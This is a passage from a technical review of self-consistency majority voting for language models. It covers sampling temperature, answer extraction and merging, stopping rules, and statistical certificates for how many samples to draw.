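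| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (points) | 8.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 7.2 |

General-purpose models mostly did best at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.7. Several models with extra training on mathematics did about equally well anywhere from 0.5 to 1.3. Du and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models trained on the task. For a given model, the best range changed little beyond 32 samples.

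They also found a way to choose a temperature without labelled questions, which they call TURN:

1. Generate samples for randomly chosen questions at temperatures of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. About 40 samples at each temperature were enough.
2. At each temperature, compute the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread.
3. Plot the logarithm of the entropy against the temperature and find where the curve stops flattening and starts to bend upwards. This marks the point where the text begins to fall apart.
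4. Use that temperature for the vote.

TURN lost 0.3 points on average, compared with 0.8 for a fixed temperature of 0.7. The half-point difference is one problem in 200, so 0.7 is a reasonable default for models like these.

Li and colleagues instead adjust the temperature separately for each question while sampling. After five samples, their program compares the gap between the vote shares of the two leading answers with a threshold of $1.16/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ samples, which comes from a standard significance test. It lowers the temperature by 0.1 if the gap is clearly below the threshold and raises it by 0.1 if the gap is clearly above. It repeats this step once, after half the samples have been drawn. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with 40 samples, this raised the average accuracy over ten starting temperatures from 36.5% to 38.7%. The accuracy at the best starting temperature rose only from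 40.8% to 41.0%, so the rule mainly helps when the starting temperature is poorly chosen. Because the rule mixes samples from different temperatures, the vote shares no longer estimate a single answer distribution.

#### Mixing temperatures

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found that Qwen3 models had nearly the same average accuracy across temperatures but solved different hard questions at different temperatures. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-4B was right in 2 of 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. Using a range of temperatures up to 1.2 raised the share of questions with at least one correct sample by 7.3 points on average, though it took about twelve times as many samples.

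Only a verifier could use those rare successes, since an answer that appears twice in 1,024 samples can't win a vote. Even for a verifier, the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because Orly and colleagues recovered much of it with a single temperature tuned to the number of samples.

#### Reasoning models

There is much less evidence on reasoning models, and most of it measures whether at least one sample is correct. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used 120 AIME problems to test a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning. With 256 samples per problem, the model solved 58.3% of the problems at least once at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6, which the experimenters were already using, and 59.1% at 0.8. Other models need very different values. Wu and colleagues ran Polaris-4B-Preview, another reasoning model built on Qwen3-4B, at 1.4 because its developers recommend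 it. The developer's recommended temperature is therefore the natural starting point.

Some providers don't let users change the temperature of their hosted reasoning models. Users can then change only the prompt, the number of samples and sometimes the amount of reasoning. A few repeated calls on typical questions will show whether the final answers vary. If only the wording varies, voting won't improve accuracy.

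### Top-p and top-k

Two other settings limit which tokens the program can draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In both cases the program rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%. In the earlier example, the four candidates for the next word had probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. With top-p at 0.9, the program drops the last candidate because the first three add up to 92%, and rescales those three to 48%, 36% and 16%. With top-k at 2, it keeps only the first two, at 57% and 43%.

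These limits cut off the long tail of bad tokens that makes high temperatures risky. In the simulation with 10 good and 30,000 bad tokens, a top-k of 20 would leave only 10 bad ones, and the chance of drawing a bad token at a temperature of 1.0 would fall from 12% to under 0.01%. The benefit is smaller in real text. Du and colleagues used a top-k of 20 in their mathematics tests and still lost 7 points at a temperature of 1.1.

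Wang and colleagues used a top-k of 40 for three of their models and none for GPT-3, and found that the vote was not sensitive to top-k or top-p either. A top-p of 0.95 is common in recent experiments. A very low top-p hurts the vote for the same reason a very low temperature does.

### Varying the prompt

Another way to make samples differ is to reword the prompt for each one. In the original experiments on LaMDA, a vote over different prompts with greedy decoding did much worse than a vote over random samples from one prompt. Wang and colleagues also tested a flawed prompt by replacing the numbers in the worked examples' reasoning with random ones, which could produce statements such as 7 + 6 = 5. LaMDA's greedy accuracy on GSM8K fell from 17.1% to 14.9%. A vote over 40 samples with the flawed prompt reached 23.4%, which was better than greedy decoding with the correct prompt but worse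 than the 27.7% from a vote with the correct prompt. When the examples contained only equations, voting raised accuracy just from 5.0% to 6.5%, probably because such short reasoning leaves little room for samples to differ.

Rewording can be combined with random sampling. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, gave GPT-4o-mini prompts with different roles, instructions, rephrasings or suggested ideas. When the ideas came from several models, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 100 samples rose from 73% to 79% on MATH and from 78.5% to 87% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. However, varied prompts did not consistently improve majority voting on MATH.

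More varied samples make the correct answer more likely to appear, but they don't necessarily make it more likely to win the vote. Suppose that with one prompt a model gives the correct answer 45% of the time and a particular wrong answer 35% of the time. With a second prompt, the figures are 25% and 45%. If half the samples come from each prompt, the correct answer gets 35% and the wrong one 40%, so the wrong answer wins, although the correct one would have won with the first prompt alone.

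Varied prompts can help a vote when each prompt makes the model check something different. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had models judge whether proofs were valid. Voting over twelve different prompts was more accurate than voting over twelve runs of the best single prompt, even though the experimenters chose the most favourable voting threshold for the repeated prompt after seeing the results. The repeated prompt also gave less stable verdicts, because on doubtful proofs the number of votes was close to the threshold and the verdict changed between runs. Merging all twelve prompts into one long prompt did no better than the basic prompt.

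With multiple-choice questions, a user can also shuffle the options, mainly to test for position bias. The program must then translate each letter back into the option it stood for before counting.

### Reading the answers

The program has to find the final answer in each sample before it can count votes. Wang and colleagues looked for the words "The answer is" and took the first number after them. A common method today is to ask the model to put its answer in a LaTeX `\boxed{}`, as *RoiRL* (2025) did. If the program asks for structured output with separate fields, the reasoning field should still come before the answer field.

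Small details of the extraction rule can lose votes. RoiRL takes the first box in the text, while *Entropy Regularization* (2026) takes the last, so they give different answers if a model also boxes an intermediate result. The extraction code in *TR-ICRL* (2026) allows only one level of brackets inside the box, so it would miss an answer such as `\boxed{\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}}`. Entropy Regularization matches the brackets properly and, if there is no box, accepts a phrase such as "the final answer is". It doesn't fall back on the last number, since that number may come from the middle of the reasoning and match the correct answer by chance.

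#### Merging equal answers

The next step is to merge different ways of writing the same answer. Suppose we ask a model ten times for the probability of getting exactly one head when tossing two fair coins. The correct answer is 1/2. One sample reaches the length limit before it gives an answer.

| Final answer as written | Samples | Votes after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3 | 3 for 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 5 for 1/2 |
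| 0.5 | 2 | (counted with 1/2) |
| 50% | 1 | (counted with 1/2) |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 for 1/3 |
| none | 1 | no vote |

If the program compares the answers as strings, 1/4 wins with three votes, but if it merges equal values, 1/2 wins with five. A program that merged the fraction and the decimal but read "50%" as 50 would still pick the right answer but understate its vote share.

This kind of error hurts answers that can be written in many ways. Whole-number answers, as on the AIME, rarely suffer from it, while fractions, roots, intervals and formulas often do. A wrong whole number can therefore beat a correct fraction. Entropy Regularization describes a procedure for deciding whether an answer matches the reference solution, and a vote can use the same procedure to compare samples with each other:

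1. Put both answers into a standard form, which includes rewriting fractions and roots and removing units, currency signs and separators between digits.
2. If both are numbers, treat them as equal when they differ by less than one millionth.
3. Otherwise, use algebra software to subtract one from the other and check whether the difference simplifies to zero, with a limit of five seconds.

RoiRL uses the algebra library SymPy to recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are equal, and compares the answers as strings if SymPy fails. No set of rules catches every pair of equivalent answers. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gives an example where the tool Math Verify did not recognise that `\dfrac{1}{4}` and `\frac{1}{4}`, which differ only in printed size, are the same fraction. In another example, both Math Verify and a standard grader rejected the answer `C` because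 the reference solution was `\text{(C)}`.

A language model can do the extracting and comparing instead. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the final answers from solutions to olympiad problems and compare them with the correct ones, and its judgements were nearly identical to those of human graders. The program should remove empty answers first. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports that another such grader made three errors in a test, all on empty answers.

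For questions with several correct options, *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) has the model judge each option separately and list all those it considers true. It then counts each complete list as one answer, so {A, C} and {A, C, D} are different answers even though they agree on three of the four options. The votes can therefore split over a single doubtful option.

### Samples without an answer

Reasoning models sometimes reach the length limit before they answer. Althoubi set a limit of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of samples from each of eight models reached it, but on AIME, 7% to 11% of samples from the reasoning models did. The limit should therefore be checked separately for each kind of question.

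Researchers usually leave these samples out of the vote but count them as wrong when measuring single-sample accuracy. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), which tests models without voting, counts both unreadable answers and failed requests as incorrect. Each convention is sensible, but together they can make voting look better than it is. Suppose a model always solves a question when it finishes, but runs out of tokens 20% of the time. Its single-sample accuracy is 80%, while a vote over five samples is right more than 99.9% of the time, because it fails only if all five run out of tokens. A higher token limit would have given the same improvement without voting.

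*Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned nothing on 51.2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, because it used up its 16,000-token budget on hidden reasoning. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain from voting over five samples was strongly correlated with how often a single sample ran out of tokens (r = 0.72). Qwen3.6-plus never ran out, and its gains were the smallest, between 0.7 and 5.7 points. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* suggests that asking the model to finish its incomplete answers could provide much of the benefit at a lower cost.

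Leaving out samples that hit the length limit can also bias the vote. If the correct solution to a question takes longer to write than a plausible wrong one, a larger share of the correct samples will be cut off, and the wrong answer may win among those that finish.

In the coin example, one of the ten samples has no readable answer and five give the winning answer, so the winner's vote share is 50% of all samples or 56% of readable answers. Anyone who reports vote shares should say which denominator they used and how many samples had no readable answer.

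It is also better to store every normalised answer than to record only whether each one was correct. If 4 of 10 samples are correct, the vote succeeds when the other six all give different answers and fails when they all give the same one, so knowing which samples were correct isn't enough to determine the accuracy of the vote. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) calculates the range of accuracies that are possible given such incomplete records. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, adding the number of missing answers and the number of available options cut this range by more than half. With full counts of each answer, its program computes the exact average accuracy of votes over all subsets of the stored samples. In 14 of 15 settings it was faster than drawing 2,000 random subsets, so it can replace that step in a pilot test.

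### Ties

An odd number of samples rules out ties only when there are two possible answers. In the earlier example of a question with answer probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, three samples give three different answers 33% of the time. RoiRL and TR-ICRL both break ties at random. Taking the tied answer that appeared first is just as fair, because independent samples are equally likely to come in any order. Taking the smallest number or the letter that comes first in the alphabet favours certain answers.

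The tie-breaking rule matters most for votes with few samples. In the same example, where the 40% answer is correct, 9.4 points of the three-sample vote's 44.6% accuracy come from ties broken in favor of the correct answer by chance. Counting every tie that included the correct answer as a success would raise the measured accuracy to 63.4%.

### Answers that can't be matched as strings

Sampled summaries, explanations and programs are almost never identical, so an exact-match vote would give each response one vote. Several methods replace the vote count with another measure of agreement.

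#### Asking a model to choose

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) introduced Universal Self-Consistency in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. The method samples several responses from a language model, puts them all into one new prompt, and asks the model to select the most consistent one.

On mathematics problems, where an ordinary vote is also possible, Universal Self-Consistency did about as well as the vote. With eight samples from Google's PaLM 2-L, it scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% for the ordinary vote and 85.7% for greedy decoding. On TruthfulQA, a set of open-ended questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, Universal Self-Consistency raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% to 67.7%. Truthfulness was judged by another model, which predicts human ratings with 90 to 95% accuracy.

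The instruction can also be adapted to the task. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with an expert's summary, rose from 40.2 to 42.4 when the prompt asked for the most detailed summary of a government report instead of the most consistent one. This is no longer a vote, because the most detailed response may disagree with all the others.

Changing the order of the responses had little effect, but increasing their number from 8 to 16 lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues attributed the drop to the difficulty of reading a long prompt and to the model's imperfect counting. Later models are better at both, so they may handle more responses before accuracy falls.

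Small models are also poor at choosing a response from the majority. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, measured how often the chosen response belonged to the largest group among ten responses. The rate was 79% for Llama-3.1-8B, against 75% for a response picked at random. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, it was 90% against 86%.

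*PoTRE* (2026) uses a more explicit version for free-form questions about finance. A model receives 16 candidate answers and is prompted to write out its reasoning before choosing the most common one, allowing for differences in formatting and rounding. *PoTRE* keeps exact string matching for tasks with structured answers.

#### Grouping by meaning

A model can also decide, for each pair of responses, whether they give the same answer. The program then groups matching responses and returns one from the largest group. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so this takes many more calls than a single selection prompt, but the program does the counting. Semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, uses the same kind of grouping. The main difficulty is that the judgements can conflict. "In the 1940s" is compatible with both 1945 and 1947, but those two years contradict each other, so the group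 sizes depend on which pairs the program merges first.

#### Learned embeddings

Latent Self-Consistency, the method that Oh and Lee propose, compares responses by numerical summaries of their meaning. It works in four steps:

1. Sample several responses. Oh and Lee drew ten at a temperature of 0.9 with top-p at 0.95.
2. Add six special tokens to the end of each response and run the model on just these tokens, reusing its stored computations for the rest. Average the model's internal representations of the six tokens and scale the result to length 1, which gives a vector $z_i$ for response $i$.
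3. For each pair of responses, compute the cosine similarity $S_{ij} = z_i \cdot z_j$, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.
4. Return the response with the highest score

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e^{S_{ij}/0.5}$$

The exponential gives close matches much more weight than distant ones. A similarity of 1 adds 7.4 to the sum, 0.5 adds 2.7, and 0 adds 1. This keeps the score from favouring a response that is vaguely similar to all the others but not close to any of them.

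Oh and Lee trained the special tokens on responses with known final answers, so that responses with the same answer got similar vectors and those with different answers got dissimilar ones. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

The table shows each method's average accuracy on six short-answer benchmarks. It also shows how often each method chose a response from the largest group, averaged over seven tasks with short and long answers.

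| Model | Accuracy: one response | Exact-match vote | Universal | Latent | Largest group: Universal | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3 | 72.2 | 67.7 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.8 | 84.4 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 90.1 | 97.3 |

Latent Self-Consistency matches the ordinary majority vote on short answers and finds the largest group of agreeing answers far more reliably than Universal Self-Consistency. It adds at most 0.9% to the running time, while the extra prompt in Universal Self-Consistency adds 7% to 18%. Its similarity scores can also serve as confidence estimates.

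The advantage of Latent Self-Consistency is smaller on long answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, its average long-answer score was 65.2, against 64.8 for Universal Self-Consistency. For Qwen3-8B, a simple score based on overlapping words did slightly better than both, with 75.4 against 74.9 and 74.7. On the programming test HumanEval+, Llama-3.3-70B scored 75.0% with Latent Self-Consistency and 76.8% with a single response. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so people who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't use it.

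#### Running programs

Programs have an advantage over other long answers, because a computer can check whether two of them do the same thing. Voting by execution has four steps:

1. Sample several programs and discard those with syntax errors.
2. Run the rest on the same inputs.
3. Group the programs that produce the same output.
4. Return a program from the largest group.

Chen and colleagues tested this on BIRD-SQL, where the model writes database queries, and ARCADE, where it writes Python code in data-science notebooks. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and drew eight samples per task.

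| Method | BIRD-SQL, % correct | ARCADE, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 42.4 | 26.0 |
| One sample at random | 41.9 | 26.8 |
| Vote by execution, exact match | 45.6 | 29.8 |
| Vote by execution, loose match | not tested | 30.3 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 45.5 | 30.1 |

The loose match used a set of rules to treat outputs as equal when they differed only in minor ways, just as 0.5 and 1/2 should count as the same answer. Universal Self-Consistency did as well without running any code, which makes it useful where running generated code would be slow or unsafe.

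Voting by execution can fail when the inputs don't show the difference between programs that behave differently. A function that returns the largest number in a list and one that returns the last number agree on the list 1, 2, 3. When a task comes with too few inputs, researchers often have a model generate more. Programs with unrelated mistakes can also produce the same output. Two wrong database queries may both return an empty table, which would count as two votes for the same answer.

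## Deciding how many samples to draw

Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples for every question, easy or hard. Forty samples take 40 times as much compute as one, and the later samples improve accuracy only a little. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) measured these small gains in *Escape Sky-High Cost*, using GPT-4 on the MATH competition problems, where greedy decoding scored 50.44%.

| Samples per problem | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 48 | 64 |
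|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted accuracy, % | 58.92 | 59.40 | 59.77 | 59.95 | 60.07 | 60.31 |

The first 16 samples raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and the next 48 raised it by another 1.4. At the prices of the time, a run over the whole dataset with 64 samples per problem cost about 2,000 dollars.

### A fixed number of samples

The gap $\delta$ between the probabilities of a question's two likeliest answers works like the vote margin, except that neither answer has to be correct. Suppose the vote should return the model's likeliest answer with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and there are $m$ possible answers. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, solve the earlier Hoeffding bound for a number of samples that is always enough:

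$$n \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2}\,\ln\frac{m-1}{\varepsilon}$$

They also give a normal approximation, which is less safe but closer to the truth. For an error rate of 5%, and with $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ as the two highest probabilities, it works out to

$$n \approx 2.7\;\frac{p_{(1)} + p_{(2)} - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

The table applies both formulas to three questions. The last column gives the number of samples actually needed for the vote to return the most likely answer 95% of the time.

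| Answer probabilities | Gap | Always enough | Approximation | Actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 0.60 | 17 | 5 | 7 |
| 40%, 25%, 20%, 15% | 0.15 | 364 | 76 | about 80 |
| 55%, 45% | 0.10 | 600 | 268 | about 270 |

The question with the narrow gap at the bottom needs nearly forty times as many samples as the one with the wide gap at the top. This quadratic growth is specific to voting. According to *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), when a verifier picks the best sample instead, the number of samples needed grows only linearly as the gap shrinks.

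The gap is unknown in advance and varies from question to question. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that on MATH-500 the gap, measured relative to the sampling noise, was smaller and more variable on problems with higher official difficulty ratings. Any fixed number of samples is therefore too large for some questions and too small for others. Someone who still wants a fixed number, perhaps to make costs predictable, can use the pilot test to find the point beyond which more samples no longer raise voted accuracy by a worthwhile amount.

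### Stopping once the lead is clear

If the first ten samples contain nine votes for one answer, thirty more are very unlikely to change the result. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, turned this observation into a stopping rule called Adaptive-Consistency:

1. Draw one sample and update the vote counts.
2. Take the counts of the two leading answers, $v_1$ and $v_2$. Let $\theta$ be the leader's share of all the votes that would go to these two answers if sampling continued forever. Before any votes, treat every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
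3. Compute the probability, given the votes so far, that $\theta$ is above one half. The updated distribution of $\theta$ is a Beta distribution with parameters $v_1+1$ and $v_2+1$, so the probability is

$$P\big(\theta > \tfrac12\big) = \frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}{\int_{0}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}$$

4. Stop and return the leader if this exceeds 95%. Otherwise draw another sample, up to a limit of 40.

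When all the votes agree, $v_2$ is zero and the formula reduces to $1 - (1/2)^{v_1+1}$. Three unanimous votes give 1 − 1/16 = 93.75%, which is not enough. Four give 1 − 1/32 = 96.9%, so the program stops at four. Votes for a second answer delay the stop:

| Votes for the runner-up | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes the leader needs | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

Aggarwal and colleagues started from a Dirichlet distribution, which covers all the answers seen so far, but the Beta formula, which covers only the top two, is faster to compute and performed about the same. On 17 datasets and three models of the time, Adaptive-Consistency drew 3.3 times fewer samples than a fixed vote on average and up to 7.9 times fewer, and lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy. It saved more samples on models whose answers agreed more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 10 samples instead of 40, while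 the weaker Vicuna-13B needed about 22.

#### Agreement within a window

Adaptive-Consistency checks after every sample, so it has to draw samples one at a time, which is slow. The method in *Escape Sky-High Cost* draws them in small batches, called windows, and the samples within a window can run in parallel. If all the answers in a window are the same, the method stops and returns that answer. Otherwise it draws another window. If it reaches the sample limit without a unanimous window, it takes an ordinary majority vote over all the samples. Li, Yuan and colleagues used windows of 5 with a limit of 40 samples, except on MATH, where they used windows of 8 with a limit of 64.

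With GPT-4 on GSM8K, this took 8.0 samples per question on average and matched the 40-sample vote's accuracy of 89.29%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it took 14.7 samples and scored 85.67%, while a fixed vote with the same average number of samples scored 84.82%. But on MATH, Llama-2 7B used 62.5 of its 64 samples. It got under 8% of those problems right and almost never gave the same answer eight times in a row, so sampling rarely stopped early.

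With a small window, sampling can stop early on the less likely answer when the question is close. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. All five samples in a window give the likelier answer with probability 0.6⁵ = 7.8% and the other with probability 0.4⁵ = 1.0%, so about one early stop in nine returns the less likely answer. With a window of eight, it is about one in 27. Li, Yuan and colleagues put the chance of such a mismatch at no more than 0.2% with a window of eight, but they used a normal approximation. The exact chance that all eight samples give an answer with a probability just under one half is almost 0.4%, and a hard question can go through eight windows, each of which could produce a mismatch.

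#### Leaving room for unseen answers

A leader might also lose to an answer that hasn't appeared yet. The stopping rule in *Best-of-∞* allows for this. Komiyama and colleagues add one extra category for all unseen answers and give it a small weight $\alpha$, which they set to 0.3. If the $s$ answers seen so far have counts $N_1, \dots, N_s$, the program draws 1,000 random sets of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $N_1, \dots, N_s, \alpha$. The fraction of sets in which the current leader comes out on top estimates $P$, the probability that it is the model's likeliest answer. The program then computes a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the votes support the leader:

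$$\mathrm{BF} \approx s\,\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Sampling stops when the Bayes factor passes a threshold. Without $\alpha$, a single vote would make the leading answer certain, because no other answer would have any weight. With $\alpha = 0.3$, one vote gives a Bayes factor of 4.3, three unanimous votes give 37 and four give 89. A threshold of 30 stops the program after three unanimous votes, and a threshold of 100 stops it after five. In their experiments, Komiyama and colleagues also added one to each count to make the program stop sooner.

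With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, this rule matched the accuracy of a fixed 10-sample vote with an average of 3 samples, and that of a fixed 100-sample vote with an average of about 10. It reduced tokens by a smaller proportion than samples, because it stops early mainly on easy questions, where each sample tends to be short.

Other rules use more than the vote counts. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates ordinary chains of thought with samples in which the model writes a program. It treats agreement between the two kinds as a strong reason to stop, and also runs the Beta test in case one answer dominates without such agreement. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model's confidence in each sample. It cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 while staying within 0.4 points of the full vote's accuracy.

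### Why repeated checking breaks ordinary guarantees

The 95% figure in Adaptive-Consistency would be accurate across questions, however often the program checked, if their leads were spread evenly from 0 to 1, as the rule assumes. Even then, it would not guarantee a 5% error rate on any particular question.

When two answers to a question each have a probability of 50%, neither is more likely, but the Beta test applied once, after 40 samples, would still find a clear leader 8% of the time. If the program applies the test after every sample, it finds one 42% of the time within the same 40 samples, because each check is another chance for luck to produce a clear leader and the program stops the first time that happens. It stops after only four samples in 12.5% of cases, which is how often four fair coin tosses all agree.

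This doesn't reduce accuracy in an exact tie, because more votes wouldn't favour either answer. On close questions in general it can reduce accuracy only slightly, which helps explain why Adaptive-Consistency lost so little accuracy. The error rate matters more when someone acts on the claim that the model has a settled answer. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of emergency-room triage, where a model's score could decide how soon a patient sees a doctor.

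Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, adds up the evidence for one hypothesis over another after each observation and stops when the total crosses a boundary. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, built a stopping rule on it that worked well in experiments. They explain that Wald's error guarantee doesn't carry over, because his theorem needs two hypotheses fixed in advance. In a vote, the program estimates the rates it is testing from the samples, and the answer under test changes whenever another takes the lead.

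### Tests that allow checking at any time

Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate however often the program checks and whenever it decides to stop. They work like a series of bets. Choose a candidate answer $c$ before the counted samples begin, for instance from a small separate batch. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each sample, stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of the money at even odds that the sample will end in $c$. After $n$ samples the gambler has

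$$M_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda Y_t)$$

where $Y_t$ is 1 if sample $t$ ended in $c$ and −1 if it didn't. If $c$ has at most half the probability, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the money doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, says that the chance of such a gambler ever reaching $1/\varepsilon$ dollars is at most $\varepsilon$. For an error rate of 5%, the program can therefore stop as soon as the gambler has 20 dollars, and it can look after every sample.

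With $\lambda = 0.5$, each sample that agrees multiplies the money by 1.5 and each one that disagrees halves it. Seven unanimous samples bring it to 17.1 dollars and eight to 25.6, so the test passes at eight. If one early sample disagrees, the test needs eleven samples in total. With a smaller $\lambda$, the money grows more slowly but shrinks less with each disagreement, so most methods split the starting dollar across several values of $\lambda$.

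#### Three versions of the test

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's Martingale Majority Certificate doesn't need a candidate chosen beforehand, because it notes which answers are first and second before each sample. It keeps one bet on the leader against the runner-up and another on the leader against all the remaining answers combined, and it stops when both have won enough. Combining the remaining answers avoids a separate test for each one, but makes the test stricter than necessary. If the probabilities are 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15%, the leader is behind the last three answers together, and the test should almost never pass. A more general version reduces this problem by testing several runners-up one by one.

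CITE, the method that Ota and colleagues propose, certifies that a candidate chosen in advance is the single likeliest answer, even if it has far less than half the probability. It needs no list of possible answers. At an error rate of 5%, it allots a third of the error to each of three calculations:

1. A bet on the candidate against the current runner-up, which has to reach 60 dollars.
2. A lower limit on the candidate's probability, which holds at every check.
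3. An upper limit on the probability of any answer that hasn't appeared yet. After 20 samples this is about 24%, and after 50 it is about 12%.

The program stops when the bet has succeeded and the candidate's lower limit is above the upper limit for unseen answers. The expected number of samples depends on the gap and the candidate's probability, but not on how many different answers the model could give.

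Singh and Chowdhury's test certifies an answer only if it has more than half the probability. It starts a separate bet for each answer when that answer first appears, so a change of leader doesn't invalidate anything. To keep the total error at 5%, the target rises with each new answer: 40 dollars for the first to appear, 120 for the second, 240 for the third. A reward model, meaning a model trained to score responses, sets the size of the bets. If its scores are poor, the money grows more slowly, but the error guarantee still holds. For small error rates, the number of samples needed for an answer with probability $\theta_a$ is roughly

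$$\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\theta_a \ln(2\theta_a) + (1-\theta_a)\ln\big(2(1-\theta_a)\big)}$$

At a 5% error rate, this is about 8 samples for an answer with 90% probability and about 150 for one with 60%. If the program reaches its limit before any answer passes, it returns the answer with the highest reward-weighted vote, without a certificate.

#### What certification costs

A guarantee can be so expensive that it saves nothing. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proved that a different rule is valid at any time. After $k$ samples, it stops if the gap between the top two vote shares is more than

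$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2k(k+1)/\varepsilon\big)}{2k}}$$

When every sample agrees, the gap is 1, its largest possible value. At a 5% error level, the threshold doesn't fall below 1 until the 53rd sample. Mouzouni's experiments drew at most 20 samples per question, so this rule could never stop early. Mouzouni instead used a rule that can stop after nine unanimous samples but has no guarantee under repeated checking.

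The figure of 53 is specific to this rule, which divides its 5% error allowance among all possible stopping times in advance and so leaves less than 0.002% for the 53rd check. Betting tests can stop sooner. By their formulas, CITE and Singh and Chowdhury's test need at least seven unanimous samples at a 5% level, and in practice they may need a few more. An answer with exactly half the probability comes up four times in a row 6.25% of the time, so no test of a candidate chosen in advance can always accept four unanimous votes and keep its error rate at 5%. Certified stopping can therefore save samples on easy questions under a limit of 20, but not under a limit of five.

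### What a certificate covers

All of these rules concern which answer the model is most likely to give. Ota and colleagues describe their guarantee as "distinct from answer correctness". If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, an anytime-valid test will certify it after roughly as many samples as it would need for a correct answer given 90% of the time. A better stopping rule brings accuracy closer to limit accuracy, the accuracy of an unlimited vote, but can't reliably raise it above that.

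Singh and Chowdhury found that when their test stopped early and certified an answer, the answer was correct 94.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the less strict Martingale Majority Certificate.

A certificate for one question is also weak evidence of how the model behaves on a whole task. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, sampled Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly on GSM8K and AIME problems. For each problem, they chose a candidate answer from a few pilot samples and measured its probability on fresh ones. The candidate's probability averaged 98% on GSM8K and 42.5% on AIME. Although the AIME average was below half, a standard betting test still certified an answer on 24% of the AIME problems. These certificates can be valid for their own problems, but they don't show that the model usually has a majority answer on AIME.

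Drawing more samples from the same problem adds little information about the average over a task. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe estimated a correlation of 0.48 between samples from the same AIME problem, relative to samples from different ones. At that level, even unlimited samples from one problem are worth only about two independent samples for estimating the average. With a fixed number of samples, the best way to estimate it is to draw one sample from each of many problems.

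A similar problem arises when a program generates the beginning of a chain of thought once and then samples many continuations from it. The votes share any correct or mistaken steps in that beginning, and a certificate covers only the answers that follow from it. The guarantees are exact for an ordinary majority vote, which uses independent samples from one prompt.

### Splitting one budget across many questions

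Early stopping makes the total cost unpredictable, because it depends on how many questions turn out to be easy. Someone with a fixed budget and a batch of questions can instead decide how to divide the samples among them. Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, proposes doing this in two rounds:

1. Draw two samples for every question.
2. If the two answers agree, stop there. Divide the rest of the budget evenly among the questions where they disagree.
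3. Take a majority vote over all the samples for each question.

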